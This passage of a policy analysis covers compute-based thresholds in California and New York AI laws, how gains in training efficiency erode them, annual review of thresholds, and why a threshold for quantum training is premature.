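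California and New York could add a similar power of designation. It would also help with ordinary progress in training efficiency, which erodes thresholds faster and more certainly than quantum computing would. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, far below both states' thresholds. Sastry and colleagues note that the most capable models would probably still exceed a threshold, because leading developers keep using more computation. They recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. California's new law requires the state's Department of Technology to make an annual assessment, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators chose annual recommendations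 over letting the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, so changing the definition would require a new law.

Regulators do not yet need a special threshold for quantum training. The 2023 executive order set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, so limits can differ by type of model. But the government knew roughly how much computation those models used. Nobody can choose a sensible number of qubits or gates for quantum training until someone has designed a method that works.
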